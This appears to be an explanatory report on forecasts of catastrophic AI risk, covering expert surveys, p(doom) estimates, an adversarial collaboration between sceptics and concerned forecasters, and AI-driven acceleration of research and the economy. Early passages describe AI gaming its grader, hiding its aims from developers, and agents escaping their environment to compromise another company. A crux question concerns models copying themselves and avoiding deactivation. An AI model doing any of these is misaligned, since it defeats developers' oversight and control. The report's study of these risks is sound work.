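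Much of the current concern is about training that rewards an AI for gaming its grader. Suppose a developer trains an AI to write software and rewards it whenever the code passes a set of tests. The AI might learn to write good code, or it might learn to pass the tests by any available means. Training reinforces both approaches whenever both pass the tests. The problem gets worse as AI takes on work that people find hard to check.

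Cheating on a test is very different from taking over the world, but an AI that pursues high scores, or any other unintended goal, could do better by gaining control of whatever stands in its way, including the people who grade it. It might also hide its aims until long after its release, but Carlsmith calls this a fairly specific behaviour. The AI would have to care about the distant future, expect to gain from waiting, and deceive developers who were looking for deception.

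At least one serious failure of control has already happened. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its work on new models. The incident supports both the worry that agents will do things their developers didn't intend and the sceptics' expectation that developers will react to early harm. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has since described a worse possibility, in which agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control.

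Competition makes it harder to react by slowing down. If a safer method costs more or produces a weaker model, a company that uses it falls behind competitors that don't. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. But the Trump administration regards slowing down as dangerous in itself. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," a Treasury official said, according to Axios.

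The employees were also worried about speed. Their companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and the employees warn in the statement that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Carlsmith notes that fast progress would leave people less time to react to early failures and would make a lead of a few months a much larger advantage for an AI, or for whoever controlled it.

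Speed therefore matters most at the step where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most. A 5% chance that people fail to respond is easier to defend if years pass between a trillion-dollar disaster and a possible takeover. Countries have cut back nuclear power after accidents and have refrained from cloning humans. Those examples are much less reassuring if only weeks pass. The employees' statement doesn't estimate how likely such fast progress is, and it also says that AI could make the world dramatically better.

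### Recent estimates by individuals

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

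Hubinger's estimate is for literal extinction within ten years, whereas the median AI expert in the XPT gave only a 3% chance of extinction by 2100. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His statement can't be compared directly with Hubinger's figure because it gives no percentage or date, and because people could permanently lose control of AI without all of them dying.

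Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Other public figures often give their "p(doom)", or probability of doom. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists several:

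- Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher: 99.99%
- Dario Amodei: 10% to 25%
- Elon Musk: around 20%
- Geoffrey Hinton: 10% to 20%
- Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer: no figure, but "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust"

Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, so differing definitions may explain part of the spread in estimates. Hinton says that anyone who gives a probability of doom is making a wild guess.

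The word "catastrophic" is just as ambiguous. A chart in Scribner's article shows experts giving a 21% chance of catastrophic harm from AI-related cyberattacks and weapons between 2025 and 2030, and nearly 13% for harm from false information. LEAP's experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but LEAP counts only events that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The experts in Scribner's chart were almost certainly thinking of something much milder, because it is hard to believe they saw a 13% chance of false information killing that many people within five years.

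Lists of public estimates are also a poor guide to what researchers in general believe. A researcher who thinks the risk is 0.5% has little reason to announce it, and a journalist has little reason to report it.

### Which experts to ask

Surveys can reach researchers who don't make public statements. Since 2016, Katja Grace's project AI Impacts has run several surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered. The survey included a question on the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

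About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

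People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of a small meeting for leaders in that field asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published. Their answers ranged from 5%, which was the median AI researcher's estimate in 2023, to 95%.

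The most extreme result comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of people at a Harvard University event on the subject. They answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question before it began.

| Group | How people came to answer | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Invited because of their publications | 5% | 16.2% |
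| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Attended a meeting on existential risk | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience | Chose to attend an event on AI risk | about 50% | 50.5% |

Selection is the obvious explanation for these differences. People who think the risk is tiny rarely choose a career in reducing it or attend an evening event about it. One critic of the February survey estimated that the invited group represented only about 30% of the thinking in AI safety, and pointed out that the organisers had given attendees essays by prominent members to read. The safety leaders' agreement is therefore weak evidence, because people who studied the subject and disagreed would mostly not have been at the meeting. The leaders could still be right, since someone who studies a danger and finds it serious has a good reason to work on it.

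Both surveys ask about extinction and disempowerment in a single question, so the 25% median is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies. People may have very different views of the two outcomes. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which this person thought might not make the future bad.

### Who answers a survey, and what it asks

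About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If the other 85% were much less worried, the true median could be well below 5%. To try to prevent this, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid people to take part, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which suggests that few quit when they saw questions about extinction.

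AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, which is good evidence that the result isn't explained by large numbers of strongly worried people choosing to respond. But it also makes the figure weaker as expert opinion, because someone who has hardly considered the question may say 5% just because it sounds suitable for an unlikely event. The safety leaders have thought about the risk a great deal, but they are far from a random sample.

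The organisers could check directly whether some groups were less likely to respond. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to answer, but those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. A later version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* concludes that most groups responded at similar rates. Such checks can't detect people who didn't respond because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to answer, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some told people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every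 task. The extinction question with the 5% median doesn't include that assumption, but Dietterich didn't answer that one either.

The same survey shows how much wording can change a forecast. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The risk answers varied much less, with medians of 5% or 10% on four questions about extinction or similar outcomes. But the researchers might have given much lower figures if they had answered in odds, as members of the public did in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment.

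A University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers seems to contradict these results. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that their answers suggest they are not concerned. AI Impacts replies that only 4% of the people invited to that survey responded. The two findings may also be compatible, because a researcher can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still be more concerned about misinformation or surveillance, which are already causing harm.

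By late 2026, more than half of the researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Their views on policy don't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 2% might want a slowdown because the stakes are so high, while someone who puts it at 20% might oppose one for fear that a less careful country would take the lead.

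## What sceptical and concerned forecasters disagree about

Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed about extinction when they all assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, so something besides the arrival date must divide them. To find out what, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. In this method, opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds.

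Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might misunderstand each other, expect different things from AI by 2030, expect different things in the longer run, or have different general views of how the world works.

### Eight weeks of debate

The institute deliberately chose people who disagreed. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The other 11, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The institute expected each of them to put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%. Because of this selection, the results can't show how common either view is.

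Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had an hour-long video call with someone from the other group. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics also had to read material on the case for concern, and most attended question sessions with AI risk specialists.

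| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two groups' median forecasts barely converged, although by the end the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group gave almost the same estimate. Several of the people who changed their forecasts did so because of news about AI policy, but a few responded to the discussion. One sceptic went from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of concern about a period when AI is gaining control over people but is not yet clearly superior to them.

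The definition of existential catastrophe explains little of the gap. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median forecast rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%.

### Whether they understood each other

After the debate, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics correctly reported that the concerned group was worried about rapid progress, the difficulty of aligning AI and the pressure on companies to cut corners. The concerned group correctly reported that the sceptics thought that extinction would require many separate failures and that killing everyone would be hard. Misunderstanding the basic arguments is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the dispute.

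But people can repeat an argument without seeing why others find it convincing. Some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. More time or a different format might have helped, but the sceptics had already spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject.

### How to measure a crux

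A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 cruxes that could be answered by 2030. The institute turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of most of these, and about an hour on each of four others, one of which extended to 2070.

For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the risk of existential catastrophe if it was. The institute already had their overall estimates of the risk, so it could calculate the risk their estimates implied if the answer was no.

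One question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. The table shows the answers of two participants, called Blake and Yael in the study. This question's effect on them was the median among the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

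| | Risk now | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Yael's last figure follows from the other three:

(22.9% − 0.315 × 30.5%) / 0.685 ≈ 19.4%

Yael's two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present estimate. Because the average change is always zero, the institute instead measured how much learning the answer would improve a person's expected log score on the main question. It then compared this with the improvement from knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For Yael, the answer about METR would provide about 1.4% of that improvement.

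A similar calculation shows how far the answer would bring two people together. Blake and Yael now differ by 22.7 percentage points. They would differ by 30.3 points if the answer was yes and by 19.2 if it was no. The institute gave "yes" a probability of 22.2%, a compromise between their two forecasts, which makes the expected gap

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The answer should therefore close about one point of the gap. The institute's own measure, which uses logarithms so that changes in small probabilities count for more, gives a reduction of 5.35%. (The study prints an expected gap of 21.48 points, apparently because it applied this percentage to the gap in points.)

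This question was the best at bringing the two sides together. For 49 of the 121 pairs, one of its two versions would reduce disagreement more than any other question due to resolve by 2030. But most of the expected agreement comes from the case in which METR finds nothing and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried, not from both groups moving towards each other.

### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

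Rosenberg and colleagues describe two hypothetical people, Alice, who puts the risk of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so finding out would remove about 99% of their disagreement.

Blake and Yael, by contrast, disagree somewhat about whether AI will develop the three abilities, but far more about how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. Even if both learned that AI had developed them, Yael would think a catastrophe more than 100 times as likely as Blake would. Their different expectations about the abilities can therefore explain only a small part of their dispute.

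Something before 2030 might still bring the groups much closer, despite the 5% figure. Several of the events together might change minds more than any one of them, but nobody forecast the risk on that assumption. The participants may also have missed a question whose answer would bring the groups closer than the ones they considered.

The sceptics' low starting point also limits the result. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Very confident people must expect most new evidence to change their estimates little, whether or not their confidence is justified.

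### What would change each side's mind

The two groups mostly differed on which questions mattered most. The table shows some of the questions that mattered most to each group, with that group's median answers. Before any of these events, the median estimate of the risk was 0.1% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned group.

| Event by 2030 | Group it matters to | Chance of yes | Risk if yes |
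|---|---|---|---|
| The XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | Sceptics | 5% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% |
| AI sways a democratic election without human direction | Sceptics | 0.3% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | Concerned | 20% | 6% |
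| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | Concerned | 5% | 2% |

The sceptics mostly said that seeing dangerous technology or harmful behaviour would change their forecasts, while the concerned group mostly named progress on alignment. A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's median forecast from 25% to 2%, but wouldn't change the median sceptic's.

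Some popular topics had little effect on either group's estimates. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI before releasing it. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and some pointed out that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

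People in the same group could also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2070, the world economy would produce at least 15% more in a year than in any earlier year. The median concerned participant said 43% and the median sceptic said 2%. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk and four thought it made no difference.

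Vincent, a concerned participant, put the risk at 60% with this growth and about 14% without it, reasoning that AI that can transform the economy probably has much in common with AI that can end the world. Stella, also in the concerned group, put it at 1% with the growth and about 20% without it. The question didn't count anything produced by AI outside human control, so Stella took a "yes" to mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Both arguments make sense, so readers can't simply treat a forecast of AI's economic impact as a forecast of danger.

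The exact rankings of the questions deserve little weight. Each group had only 11 people, so many of the differences could be due to chance, and some answers changed a lot with further thought. One question was how high people would put the risk if AI had already caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median answer was 37% when they spent ten minutes on it, but 17% when they spent about an hour. The general pattern, that the two groups look for different kinds of evidence, is more convincing than any single figure.

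### What has happened since 2023

AI's progress in mathematics since 2023 should have done little to settle the dispute. Both groups forecast whether AI would solve at least one of a list of famous problems, including the Millennium Prize problems, by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, but both expected that a solution would barely change their view of the risk. People aren't always good at predicting what will persuade them, though. Members of the concerned group hadn't expected new AI policies to matter much, yet some of them cited policy news as their reason for lowering their forecasts.

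AI has also come much closer to passing a test that requires it to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI completing very large software engineering (SWE) projects when the results are easy to check. Both groups had expected AI to pass the test, with median probabilities of 70% for the sceptics and 65% for the concerned group, so success would do little to settle their disagreement.

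It is less clear whether AI can speed up its own development. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes some progress in measuring how well AI does AI research, but also significant disagreement. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters brought forward their median dates for AI becoming more valuable to a leading AI company than all its human software engineers, one from late 2029 to mid-2028 and the other by a similar amount.

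The question about METR stays open until the end of 2030. The escape of OpenAI's agents is closer to the real-world evidence the sceptics wanted than any theoretical argument is. But the question resolves "yes" only if an evaluator concludes that leading models have all three abilities, and one incident can't establish that.

Even a clear "yes" might not bring everyone's estimates closer together. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, but some concerned participants would become less worried. One would drop their estimate from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous AI with these abilities would probably hide them, so an AI that showed them openly would probably be safe.

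The answer to each group's top question depends on whether people change their minds. The institute can't answer the sceptics' question until it surveys the XPT superforecasters again in 2030. The concerned group's question names five researchers, including Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda, and the answer is yes only if three of the five halve their estimates. Christiano has not suggested in his recent warnings that his estimate has fallen, and Nanda still puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more.

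### The next thousand years

Like the sceptics, the concerned group expected AI to outperform people at most mental work by 2100, giving this a median probability of 88%. At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about the following centuries. It defined severe harm as AI causing human extinction, cutting the population to less than half its 2023 level, or making life so bad that the median country's average life rating fell below 4 out of 10. That rating was about 5.7 at the time.

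| Median chance of severe harm from AI | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40% because the medians come from different people.)

The forecasts for the whole thousand years are close, while those for this century differ almost fivefold. Much of the dispute over severe harm is therefore about timing. The concerned group thought most of the danger would be over if humanity got through this century safely, whereas the sceptics expected the danger to grow.

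The groups agreed about the total but seemed to fear different outcomes. The institute asked about particular outcomes only for the period up to 2100, and the groups gave very different answers.

| Median chance by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
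| AI more than halves the population, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Life becomes very bad, mainly because people misuse AI | 4% | 2% |
| Life becomes very bad because of AI, without people intending it | 2.5% | 1% |
| Life becomes very good, with a rating above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI exists, but few people use it | 20.4% | 4% |

Extinction makes up about two-thirds of the severe harm that the concerned group expected by 2100, but less than 1% of what the sceptics expected. These shares are rough because they come from adding medians. Most of the sceptics' total comes from a world in which people survive but live badly, for example under a dictatorship that uses AI to watch everyone. Their higher forecasts for later centuries may also be mostly about misery. The thousand-year figures therefore don't establish that the sceptics think extinction is as likely over that period as the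 concerned group thinks it is by 2100.

The concerned group was also nearly three times as likely to expect a very good world. Its members expected AI to change life enormously, for better or worse, while the sceptics put more weight on outcomes in which AI changed less or people chose not to use it.

That helps explain why the sceptics could expect powerful AI by 2100 even though their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450. In follow-up calls and written comments, they pointed to self-driving cars, where the last few difficult situations have taken much longer to solve than the rest. AI that handles 95% of mental work might still need people for important tasks, and it might need capable robots before it could take control of the physical world. Three of the 11 sceptics thought AI would never replace humans in this way.

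### Different starting points

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* summarises Karger's view that sceptics tend to see the world as more resilient, and that the two groups disagree about how well people can coordinate and regulate AI. These beliefs affect how people interpret almost any news about AI. Someone who trusts institutions may expect a serious accident to lead to new rules, while someone who doesn't may expect a worse accident to follow.

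The groups also disagreed about what to assume when they couldn't foresee the details. In one call, Blake accepted that current safeguards looked inadequate and that better ones might not arrive in time. Wesley, a concerned participant, couldn't reconcile this with a risk of only one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that the world is so complex that most of the probability belongs to possibilities nobody has thought of, and Blake partly agreed. Wesley asked why people should end up fine in nearly all of those.

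Neither position follows from the facts about AI alone. Blake could point to the many predicted disasters that never happened, such as the computer failures feared at the start of 2000. Wesley argued that humanity's long survival is little comfort when something more capable than humans arrives for the first time. Both would agree that an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, but Blake would apply this to the claim that humans will go extinct within a lifetime, and Wesley to the claim that they will stay safe alongside something much smarter.

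A difference in outlook is the hardest of the four explanations to test, because almost any disagreement that remains after a long discussion could count as evidence for it. It does fit who the participants trust. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said they wouldn't change their forecasts even if the researchers became much less worried. The concerned group would give some weight to superforecasters becoming more worried, but much less than the sceptics would.

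Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably not planning to copy their peers. If people whose reasoning participants trust have changed their minds by 2030, there is probably new evidence that would convince participants too. But when people don't trust the other side's reasoning, disagreement can grow even if nothing dramatic happens. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30% and would raise it to 33.8% if the alignment researchers did not become less worried. Claire, a sceptic, put it at 0.0000001% and would not change it whatever they said.

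## How far capable AI would speed up research and the economy

Both groups in the 2023 debate expected AI to outperform people at most mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about whether it would make the world economy grow much faster. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people differ mainly about what AI will be able to do: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and concluded the opposite, that people differ mainly about what happens once AI has those abilities.

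### Economic forecasts under rapid progress

A survey conducted between October 2025 and February 2026 covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted finished it. Participants forecast the US economy first without assuming any pace of AI progress, and then under slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, in scenarios much like LEAP's. The average economist gave rapid progress a 14% chance.

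The table shows median forecasts of annual growth in the late 2040s and of labour force participation, the share of people aged 16 or over who have a job or are looking for one.

| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth, rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation in 2050, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
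| Participation in 2050, rapid progress | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Karger and colleagues report that, if AI progress is rapid, experts expect economic growth of around 4% a year and a fall in labour force participation from 62% in early 2026 to 55% by 2050. Economists expected part of that fall even if AI progress is slow, largely because the population is ageing. Their median forecast under slow progress was 59.2%, so rapid progress accounts for 4.2 of the seven percentage points, or roughly 11 million of the about 270 million Americans aged 16 or over. Economists still expected unemployment of only 6%, since people who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed.

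These would be large changes, but the US has seen growth like this before, averaging about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. The economists' forecasts imply that rapid progress would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. No group's forecast came close to the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI consider possible, though the median AI expert gave a 10% chance of growth above 9.3%.

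Economists most often attributed their caution to slow adoption. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's prominent display of historical data may also have kept forecasts close to the past.

### Separating two kinds of disagreement

Two economists might both expect growth of 2% without rapid AI progress and 4% with it. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%, their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 2.6%, and they disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. Another two might both give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 3% growth with it and the other 5%. Their overall forecasts are also 2.2% and 2.6%, but they disagree only about how much rapid progress would raise growth.

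Karger and colleagues used the same logic to analyse the economists' real answers:

1. Each economist gave a middle estimate, a low one with a 10% chance of being too high, and a high one with a 10% chance of being too low. They did this both overall and assuming rapid progress. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of growth forecasts.
2. From the two curves and the economist's probability of rapid progress, the researchers worked out what that economist must expect if progress is slow or moderate. They dropped answers that contradicted one another, which were 11% to 21% of the total, depending on the question.
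3. They pooled all the economists' curves and calculated the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.
4. They divided the variance into differences between the scenarios and differences within them. Then they divided each part again, into economists' own uncertainty and disagreement between economists.

| Share of the variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
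|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in economists' forecasts comes from each economist's uncertainty about their own forecast. Economists also disagree with each other about growth in 2030, and 98% of the variance from that disagreement is about how fast the economy would grow in a given AI scenario. Only 2% is about how likely rapid AI progress is.

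These shares exaggerate the contrast. The overall forecasts differ by the same amount within each imaginary pair, but this method gives a variance of 0.04 to the pair who disagree about AI and 0.20 to the pair who disagree about economics. The second variance is higher because the method squares that pair's large gap inside the rapid scenario before multiplying by the scenario's 20% probability.

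By a rough calculation, economists' disagreement about the effects of rapid AI progress matters more to their growth forecasts for 2030 than their disagreement about how likely it is, but by less than a factor of two. The middle half of the economists put the probability of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. Rapid progress adds about one percentage point to their growth forecasts, so this range changes the overall forecast by about 0.13 points. The middle half of their forecasts for growth under rapid progress ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%. At a 14% chance of rapid progress, that range changes the overall forecast by about 0.22 points.

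Both numbers are small compared with the one-percentage-point range in the economists' overall growth forecasts, from 2% to 3%. Most of their disagreement about growth this decade is therefore probably about how the economy would grow without rapid AI progress, which depends on ageing, trade and other factors as well as less capable AI. The finding is more convincing for participation in 2050, where disagreement within scenarios is much larger. The pooled forecasts under rapid progress include about a one-in-seven chance that participation falls below 45%.

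People who chose the same scenario may also have imagined different AI. Their written explanations suggest that those who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics than described. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may leave out the people with the most extreme expectations, so Cunningham could still be right about the public debate, in which some company leaders expect AI well beyond the rapid scenario.

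### The feedback loop in AI research

The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. AI's abilities in 2050 depend heavily on whether it speeds up its own development. Better AI could make AI research faster, which would produce better AI sooner. This could happen even if a company couldn't get more chips, because AI might find ways to do more with the company's existing ones. In the November 2026 debate that Patel published, Ege Erdil described a version of this loop in which ten years of progress take about six months.

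Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each improvement doubles the speed of research. If later improvements are no harder, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and any number of them would fit within two years. If each improvement needs twice as much research as the one before, each takes 12 months. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows even though AI keeps getting better at research.

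Work that AI can't do also limits the loop. If AI did 80% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be only five times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own work, makes the same point about the tasks hardest to automate. It also names computing power as a bottleneck, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

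Other researchers doubt that AI can choose what to work on. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) spoke to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and to Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, who work at smaller AI companies. According to 张's Chinese account of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge said AI would have to repeatedly set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and set the next goal without going off course. O'Neill thought further progress might require a new kind of AI that existing models can't invent. They also discussed how models that learn from hundreds of small updates start to forget what they learned earlier.

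Despite these doubts, all three found it credible that AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years. Similarly, Patel agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Forecasts made in 2025

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters on whether AI research would accelerate. The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which counts gains from both computing power and better methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its methods need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute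 would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. On the assumption that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. METR concludes that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. But the experts' small change is odd unless they already thought AI was very likely to manage these projects. With only eight experts, it could also be chance. Both groups thought that success on day-long research tasks would reveal little, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

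The groups disagreed far more about what acceleration would do to the world. They estimated the probability of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts but did not close the gap. Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration would mean AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were divided on that, and they doubted that AGI would have such effects because of physical barriers and human intervention. This resembles the economists' study, although METR's experts were mostly people who forecast AI progress, and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

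The Forecasting Research Institute's fourth LEAP survey, in November and December 2025, also covered AI research. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five of 15 problems, only two more than earlier models combined had solved.

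The panel expected less dramatic changes in the companies that build AI. The median expert thought the largest data centres would have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, about 2.6 times the 2024 level, and superforecasters expected 86. Experts expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by then, up from $14.2 million. They gave even odds that three companies with no more than five full-time staff would each be worth at least $10 billion by the end of 2032, while superforecasters put the date at 2033.

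### Evidence from late 2026

By late 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of the work at leading AI companies. OpenAI estimates how often its agents succeed at tasks that its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for tasks completed without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
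|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these tasks are not a random sample of research. They may choose harder tasks as the agents improve, in which case the figures could understate the agents' progress. But they may also keep the work they think AI can't do. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced.

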